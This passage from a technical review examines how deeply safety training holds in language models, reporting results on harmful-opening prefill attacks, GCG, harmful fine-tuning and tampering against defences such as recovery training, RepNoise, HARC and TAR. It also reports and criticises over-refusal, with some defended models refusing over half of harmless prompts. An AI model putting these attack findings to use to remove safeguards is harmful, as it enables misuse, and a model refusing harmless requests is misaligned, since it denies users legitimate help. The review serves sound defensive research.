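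In a more informative test, they intervened while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its reply, lowering the scores of tokens the base model favoured more, in proportion to the gap between the two models. With a four-token harmful opening, this reduced the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method amplifies existing differences between the models, so safety training had apparently changed the later predictions in a useful direction, but too weakly to stop the harmful reply.

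### Training on examples of recovery

Qi and colleagues tried to push safety deeper into the reply by training on what they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The model learns to produce the refusal even though the harmful answer has begun:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

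The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own replies $y'$, to preserve its usual behaviour. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100. Azizi and colleagues' random-loop training is similar, but varies the number of loops instead of the position in the reply.

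Training Llama-2-7B-Chat this way on 256 harmful requests raised its KL divergence from the base model at later tokens and made it much more resistant to prompt-based attacks. After harmful openings of 5 to 40 tokens, its harmful compliance rate was 2.8–4.5%, compared with 42.1–57.0% before the training. On HEx-PHI, harmful compliance fell from 36.5% to 18.4% against GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the prompt. It fell from 54.9% to 11.3% against an attack that tries many sampling settings and keeps the worst reply. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The ability tests did not measure over-refusal.

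The protection extended somewhat beyond the trained depth. When training used openings of at most 5 tokens, harmful compliance was 3.0% after a 5-token opening but 41.8% after a 40-token one. When training used openings of up to 100 tokens, harmful compliance was 6.7% after a 160-token opening. The model can evidently learn to refuse late in a reply from a few hundred examples. This fits the explanation based on predictability better than the one based on position, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is unexpected and therefore gives a strong training signal.

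The original comparison doesn't separate the effect of recovery training from the effect of more safety data, but a later test does. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* further trained two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same harmful requests. One copy was trained on ordinary refusals, and the other on recovery examples, in which the refusal comes after a harmful opening. When the reply began with a 25-token harmful opening, the copy trained on ordinary refusals complied 75.3% of the time and the copy trained on recovery examples 3.8%.

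In the same study, training a model to recover from a bad start did not fully teach it to recover later in a reply. When harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, the recovery-trained model complied with 18.4% to 34.3% of requests, depending on the length of that text. Training on such interruptions reduced the range to 2.7% to 5.9%.

The results against later fine-tuning are less even. The table compares the original Llama-2-7B-Chat with the recovery-trained version after the same ordinary fine-tuning.

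| Later training data | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor data, with the trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Recovery training prevented most of the damage from training on harmless data, but after deliberate attacks the model still complied with more than half of harmful requests. The experiment had no control trained on the same amount of ordinary safety data, so extending refusal beyond the first words may not explain the whole benefit. More safety data reduced the damage in Hsiung and colleagues' tests, but 256 extra examples did not make Llama's safety more durable in Guo and colleagues' tests.

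Bach and colleagues tested how well recovery training holds up under benign LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly. They call their measure a rejection rate but treat lower values as safer, so it appears to be the share of harmful replies. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 21.4%. Recovery training and their own method, which trains the model to suppress tokens the base model favours, both scored 4.4%.

They tried their method on three newer models as well.

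| Model | Harmful replies after a harmful opening, before and after the method | Harmful replies after Dolly fine-tuning, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

The method roughly halved the harm done by fine-tuning. The improvement against harmful openings was proportionally larger in Llama and Qwen-3, so a developer who tested only those openings would overestimate how much the method had improved these models' durability.

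### Limiting change to the first five tokens

The second proposal from Qi and colleagues leaves safety concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and protects those tokens during fine-tuning. To find which tokens drive the loss of refusal, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The first few tokens had the largest gradients, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

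Fine-tuning on harmless data produced a similar pattern. The chat model tended to open replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the replies in the new examples began with the answer itself. This mismatch created large gradients at the start of the reply, and the researchers suspect these also disrupted the openings of refusals. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised compliance with harmful requests to 22.1%, close to the 25.5% reached after more than 600 updates.

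Their defence changes the loss that later fine-tuning uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a larger $\beta_t$ holds the prediction at position $t$ closer to the original model's. The effect is to multiply the ordinary gradient for each token by a weight:

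$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start of fine-tuning, the two models are identical and $w_t = 1$. If training then raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the weight falls to 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$, which almost stops learning on that token, but only to 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

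The limit has no effect at the start of fine-tuning, so they combined it with a gradual rise in the learning rate. The table shows the two measures separately, with harmful compliance for Llama-2-7B-Chat after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Later training data | Neither | Gradual start only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
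| Backdoor, with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Against harmful data, the limit provided most of the protection in two of the three tests, and in the third only the combination succeeded. For harmless data, a gradual start alone was almost as safe as both measures together, and it gave higher accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics (41.6%, compared with 37.4% for both). Early tokens may therefore seem to need protection during harmless fine-tuning largely because the first few training steps are taken too quickly, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' argument about training settings.

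The position of the limit mattered. With a weak limit on every token, harmful compliance after the 100 harmful examples was 86.2%. A strong limit on every token kept it at 0.5%, but accuracy after mathematics training fell to 2.1%. Concentrating the limit on five tokens gave most of the safety without that loss of accuracy.

These results are much stronger than those from freezing layers, though the models and training settings differ as well as the kind of restriction. With some layers frozen, fine-tuning can still change the others to produce a compliant opening, whereas a limit on the opening's probabilities applies whichever layers change. The limit works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning, because anyone with the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead.

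The limit doesn't defend against prompt attacks, because it only takes effect during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues report no prompt results for it. Combining it with recovery training would cover both prompt and fine-tuning attacks, but the combination wasn't consistently more durable than the limit alone. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, harmful compliance was 5.2%.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

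Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their answer, which gives safety training more tokens to change. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train such models to assess a request's intent in their reasoning and then act on that assessment. They first teach the format with a short round of supervised training on 100 prompts. They then use reinforcement learning to reward identifying the risk, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering safe help.

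To protect mathematics and coding ability, the method compares the gradient from safety training, $g_s$, with the gradient from reasoning tasks, $g_r$. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of $g_s$:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, g_s^\top g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

A small enough step along $\tilde g_s$ does not reduce reasoning performance, though larger steps still can.

The researchers applied the method to models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with and without harmless requests in the training data.

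| Version | Safe replies, StrongREJECT prompts | Safe replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.2% | 53.2% | 4.7% |
| SAVeR², no harmless requests | 99.6% | 98.4% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR², with harmless requests | 96.5% | 95.6% | 22.3% |

The paper's main safety scores match those of the version that refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Adding harmless requests to the training data halved over-refusal and slightly reduced safety, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as the original. In the 671-billion-parameter model, the share of answers rated safe rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of replies whose reasoning passed a stricter safety test rose from 38.0% to 73.0%.

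Sun and colleagues also report that KL divergence from the original model stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general prompts, which they present as evidence of deep alignment. But a model that has learned a new format for its reasoning would also differ from the original at many positions, so the measurement can't establish how much of the change concerns safety. They tested robustness to jailbreak prompts but not to later fine-tuning, so the sustained divergence is not yet evidence of durability.

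### Keeping the decision early

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They argue that if a short stretch of text determines the rest of the reply, a developer should use that stretch for an explicit decision. Their model first writes a line about the user's intent, then a label such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then its reply.

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the right label in the last turn of a conversation. The training conversations come from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can check the model's label without a judge. The table shows average safety on five sets of multi-turn attacks and over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts.

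| Model and version | Safe replies | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new format without training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, new format without training | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

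The best earlier methods, trained on the same conversations, reached 86.3% for Llama and 85.7% for Qwen. The new method was safer, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which understates that result.

They also measured KL divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the new format. It peaked around the position where the decision normally appears, then declined. But they measured it on ordinary replies from the original model, which contain no decision line, so the measurement can't show how much training changed predictions at the decision itself.

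Changing the decision label gives better evidence. When the label was forced to "REFUSE", even the untrained model gave a safe reply every time. When it was forced to "COMPLY", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models were still much safer than they were. Training had therefore also changed the part of the reply that comes after the label.

How far that protection extends depends on the model. When the researchers forced a refusal label and then supplied the start of a harmful answer, the trained Llama model's safety declined gradually as the supplied text grew longer. The trained Qwen model did little better than its untrained version. The method assumes an attacker controls only the user's messages, so this test goes beyond the method's intended use. As with *SAVeR²*, the reported tests do not include later fine-tuning.

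### Whether greater token depth changes more layers

How many layers fine-tuning changes and how far into a reply its effects reach can vary independently, so none of these methods has to change more layers to affect more tokens.

No one appears to have published a study comparing the changes in each layer across matched models trained to different token depths. The versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Qi and colleagues trained with openings of up to 5, 25, 50 or 100 tokens would suit this comparison, because they differ only in the maximum length of the opening.

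Some studies come close to showing which layers change when refusal is trained to hold later in a reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that training Llama and Qwen to reason before a safety decision removed the sharp peak in the refusal direction across layers, but the methods they compared differ in more than how far into the reply the training reaches. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at different points in a reply, then reads a safety signal from a chosen layer at those tokens. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the internal states there separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the replies grew longer. That signal was already present in the model, so the result does not show which layers would change if refusal were trained to hold later in a reply.

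*First Token Matters* (2026) estimates how much each layer contributes to refusal and tracks the refusal signal around the first token that reasoning models generate. In one model, the signal dropped there even for harmless requests. The paper links layers to tokens in already trained models, but it does not compare models whose refusal training extends to different points in the reply. Methods that train internal layers directly target depth in layers rather than tokens, and their durability must be tested separately.

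## Training safety into more layers, and tests of its resistance to removal

Some methods train a model's internal layers directly, on the theory that safety spread through more of the network is harder to remove. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) made this claim early and clearly in *Representation Noising*. Their method, RepNoise, is meant to destroy the information a model uses to write harmful text. They designed it for open-weight models, where the developer cannot intervene once an attacker has the weights.

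### Replacing harmful representations with noise

RepNoise trains a chat model on a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. The ascent term is the prediction loss on harmful text, which training raises because of the minus sign, making harmful answers less likely. The noise term measures at each layer how far the model's internal vectors for harmful text are from random noise. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

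The noise term is meant to remove the lower layers' usual representations of harmful text. The first and third terms alone could make harmful answers unlikely, but they might leave those representations in place, and later fine-tuning could use them.

To test RepNoise, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, with and without the defence, on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates. A classifier rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. The original model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. When RepNoise was applied without its noise term, the score reached 0.26 to 0.77. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76.

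The defence had little effect on the model's abilities. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 46% to 45%, and the model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. The researchers found no clear effect on over-refusal.

RepNoise also worked against five categories of harm that the researchers left out of its training, with scores of at most 0.14. But those categories came from the same dataset as the rest. Fine-tuning on a different set of harmful questions could break the defence, as could higher learning rates or more data. Harmless training may also weaken it. After the model had learned one of the five harmless tasks, the score from one attack rose from 0.08 to 0.27.

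### Freezing layers while building the defence

To test whether depth mattered, Rosati and colleagues rebuilt the defence with some layers frozen, then repeated the attack on the whole model. Lee and colleagues had instead frozen layers during the attack. The table gives the harmfulness score after attacks of three strengths.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 1,000 examples, medium learning rate |
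|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing the lowest 11 layers removed all the protection, while freezing the top 12 made almost no difference. The two groups are nearly the same size, so the number of frozen layers can't explain the difference. The comparison is better evidence about layer depth than one between different models, because the model, data and attacks stayed the same.

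This result supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. They conclude that an effective defence has to remove harmful information across all layers, but the defence worked without any change to the top 12. It did have to be able to change the lower layers. If those layers keep their old representations of harmful text, the residual stream still carries that information to the upper layers, and fine-tuning can teach them to use it again.

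The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the defence's depth from that of its strength. When the lowest layers are frozen, the noise term cannot change their output, so the defence is weaker as well as shallower. Freezing only the last layer left a score of 0.67 after 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, left 0.13, which looks like chance. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings, so a few of these scores could change a great deal if the experiment were repeated.

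### Missing information and slow learning

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's protection to the removal of information about harmful text, but one of their controls suggests that something else contributes. A model with random weights, which contains no such information, still reached a harmfulness score of 0.46 to 0.49 after training on 1,000 examples and 0.82 to 0.86 after 10,000. It was probably only imitating the wording of its training data, yet the RepNoise model didn't learn even that. If missing information alone explained the protection, RepNoise should not be harder to train than a random network.

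Rosati, the lead author of RepNoise, later proved with Carbo and colleagues that the amount of information in a released model cannot, on its own, guarantee slow relearning (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Two models can produce identical outputs, and so reveal the same information, but learn at different speeds.

Two models with the same output can learn at different speeds. For example, if a model's output is the product of two weights, $ab$, the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 0.25)$ give the same output. But a small training step changes the product in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second, so the second model learns about eight times as fast.

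They also construct an extreme case, a model whose final representation contains no information about the right answers but which recovers them in one training step. The model's last stage multiplies useful features by zero, so its output is constant and no probe could extract anything from it. The features are still intact before that stage, and a single update can make the multiplier nonzero. RepNoise may have failed with its lowest layers frozen for a similar reason.

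Defences of this kind have all done poorly in tests by outside researchers. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests, the best defences last only several hundred training steps, and models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. One step can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too consistent for the difference in units to be the main cause.

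### Coupling harm and refusal in late layers

Other designs concentrate on a few layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along separate directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. Some jailbreaks exploit this divergence by weakening the refusal signal while the harm signal stays strong.

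HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling) trains the model to activate both directions whenever a request is harmful. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's vectors and the two directions. For a harmful request, the loss at a chosen layer is:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m = 0.5$$

If a jailbreak leaves the harm signal at 0.6 but reduces the refusal signal to 0.1, the loss is $0 + 0.4$, and training strengthens refusal. HARC also applies a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so it resembles training on recovery examples. For harmless requests, the loss pushes both signals down, and another term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

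HARC measures the signals in layers where the two directions are most distinct from each other and each stays consistent between prompt and reply. In Llama, these were layers 25 to 28 of 32. This selection doesn't determine where HARC changes the weights. Its LoRA adapter has 84 million trainable parameters, enough at its rank to cover every attention and MLP matrix in all 32 layers.

HARC lowered Llama's average harmfulness score across four kinds of jailbreak from 0.43 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 0.16. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5% with HARC but rose to 23.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Average scores on five ability tests barely changed.

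The coupling part of the loss accounts for most of the gain in robustness, while the term that preserves predictions accounts for most of the gain in helpfulness. Adding only that term to ordinary fine-tuning reduced over-refusal from 23.9% to 6.5%, but made the model slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Adding the coupling as well reduced the average harmfulness score on three of the attacks from 0.23 to 0.12.

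HARC did not keep over-refusal as low in larger models. On CoCoNot, a second test of harmless requests, it raised refusals from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen2.5-72B. Chua and colleagues describe the new rates as close to the originals.

HARC was no more durable than ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, the HARC model was as vulnerable as the original model, and a model with ordinary safety training ended up much the same. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to defend against prompt-based attacks and did not expect it to withstand changes to the weights. They suggest that a defence that changes only two directions places little burden on users but is also easy to undo.

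Two other methods in the same test lasted longer. Circuit breakers, which push a model's whole internal vector for harmful requests away from its usual position, partly resisted the attack up to about 400 examples. RepBend resisted it throughout the test, but even before the attack it refused 87.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

The number of target layers does not explain this ranking, because the circuit breakers acted at only two layers, 10 and 20, while HARC acted at four. The circuit breakers acted lower in the network, which fits the RepNoise result, but they also changed the whole vector and used different training data. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to apply one of these losses at several depths and attack each version the same way.

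### Refining the layers that noise disturbs most

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose layers by how much damage a small disturbance does. They aimed to protect refusal against quantization and random noise, and did not test whether it survives later fine-tuning.

They first give a chat model 100 steps of ordinary safety training. Next they add noise to one layer at a time, or quantize it, and record how much the loss on safety data rises. The layers with the largest rises then receive ten steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the direction of improvement without backpropagation. With $f$ as the safety loss, $\theta$ as the weights, $v$ as a random direction and $\beta$ as a small number, the estimate is:

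$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

If adding the disturbance gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the update moves the weights in the direction opposite to the disturbance. Because the method only evaluates disturbed weights, it favours weights around which the loss stays low. The researchers prove that one such step reduces the average harm from noise, provided earlier training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. A run of 100 steps does not guarantee that.

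In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most sensitive layers were 24, 12, 31 and 29. Selecting layers by two scores from the pruning literature gave different results. SNIP, which estimates how much removing a weight would change the loss, gave layers 13 to 16, none of which are among those four. Wanda gave layers 28 to 31, which include two of them, 29 and 31. The researchers conclude that pruning scores can miss the layers that matter most for robustness. A layer can contribute a great deal to refusal and still tolerate small errors well.

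The table shows harmful compliance on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After 100 ordinary safety steps | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Then refined in all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Then refined in the sensitive layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
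| Then refined in SNIP's layers | 7.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| Then refined in Wanda's layers | 7.0% | 13.7% | 19.3% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights, it cut harmful compliance by 12 percentage points, and refining all layers cut it by another 2.3, apparently seven prompts out of 300. Refining the sensitive layers gave no benefit on this measure with 4-bit weights, but did better than refining all layers when activations were also at 4 bits. Under quantization, sensitivity was a better guide for choosing layers to refine than either pruning score. Under strong weight noise, all three choices of layers gave the same 10.7%.

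Gains this small could also come from a change in rounding errors, without refusal becoming more robust in general. Refining all layers changed the model's perplexity by only 0.0002 and left its harmful compliance at full precision unchanged. But Kaya's experiments showed that the exact pattern of rounding errors can shift refusal by several points, and ten tiny updates could alter that pattern. Repeating the refinement with different random seeds would show whether this explains the gains.

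### Training against simulated tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, takes no position on which layers matter. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a form of adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, the objective is:

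$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$, and the second term preserves ordinary abilities. Any layer can change if that helps the model withstand the attack. The developers applied the method to refusal and to knowledge about weapons, and reported that it was the first to hold up in their own adversarial tests.

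Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested TAR and other defences under the same conditions. Their main comparison covers 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. Two use harmless fine-tuning data, six use harmful data, and one disturbs the model's internal vectors while it runs. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that also badly damage the model's general ability. Without it, one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

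Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of different defences, including circuit breakers and TAR. The undefended model scored 0.88.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any attack it also reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% for the undefended model to about 18%. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because StrongREJECT scores also depend on response quality, a less capable model can score lower without refusing more often. Some or all of TAR's apparent gain may therefore come from this loss of ability.

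Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers, and applied each to three models. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Four other defences left the score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. The last two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after an attack.

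A defence may work less well on a new model with its original settings, so the researchers also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned each against a weakened attack of at most 64 training steps, with 2% harmful data, then searched again for the best attack settings. Booster cut the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

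These defences, like freezing selected layers, may therefore help when a little harmful data gets into a training set by accident. Tuning their settings reduced the performance loss they cause but didn't eliminate it. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with the original settings and by 8 after tuning.

TamperBench measures how much a determined attacker can achieve but not the effort required, so a defence that tripled the number of examples an attacker needed could score the same as no defence. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues define success by that effort, and the benchmark does not include their defence, RepNoise, so the TamperBench results do not directly refute theirs. The TamperBench results do show that a defence's success against a few fixed attacks predicts little about its performance once the attacker can search for better settings.

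### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also avoid teaching a model dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of this approach, filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the filtered subject, far more than any defence added after pretraining has withstood in outside tests.

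Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute the explanation for that resistance. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on questions about the missing subject for 293 updates, with three random seeds. They also tested rescaled copies, which gave the same outputs as the originals but learned at different speeds, as in the two-weight example.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
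|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the original resistance was an artifact of how the weights happened to be scaled. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, but the filtered model was still 6 points behind on new questions, and three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real. The researchers also compared a filtered model rescaled for speed with an unfiltered one left as released, although an attacker could rescale either. They used plain gradient descent, and their proof does not cover the adaptive optimizers that most people use for language models.

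The experiment does show that the number of training steps is a poor measure of how much a model has to relearn, because an unfiltered model can be made to look resistant even though it still has all its earlier knowledge.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppresses a subject during pretraining, in addition to filtering it out of the data. The method alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that raise the model's loss on the unwanted subject, which was medicine in this study. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression also affected what the model learned about other subjects, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

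RepNoise's ascent term also raises the loss on unwanted text, but it gave little protection when used alone on a finished chat model, with harmfulness scores of up to 0.77 after an attack. The two studies measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the timing of the training may matter more than the loss. Every layer is still forming during pretraining, whereas later training can meet the same objective more easily by changing the last few layers, which is where Rosati, Wehner and colleagues found the largest weight changes when they left out the noise term.

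A model that never learned a subject lacks the knowledge in every layer, so these experiments cannot show whether its ignorance lasts because it spans every layer or because the content is missing.

### Why ignorance can outlast refusal

An attacker needs far more data to teach a model a scientific field it has never learned than to remove its refusals, because the data has to supply the field's content, however the weights are scaled. A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the relevant knowledge, in which case fine-tuning only has to change which kind of reply it gives. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a few dozen examples were often enough to do this.

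Casper and colleagues found the same divide in research on data filtering. Removing whole fields of science or engineering from the training data can produce lasting safeguards, but removing toxic text or a narrow scientific topic does not, nor does choosing data to shape refusal. Results also depend on how developers filter the data, since one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had little effect.

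Keeping a model ignorant does not prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter. It is also hard to do where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Casper and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same material. Similarly, a model with no medical knowledge could not help a clinic write its notes.

Filtering a model's training data also does not make it refuse. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text that contained the answer. A filtered model with web search could find such texts itself, although nobody has tested whether its missing knowledge makes it worse at searching for them. Adding circuit breakers stopped the filtered model from using supplied documents, but tampering removed that protection.

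Even a defense that takes thousands of training steps to remove may not stop an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data may be harder, though they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.
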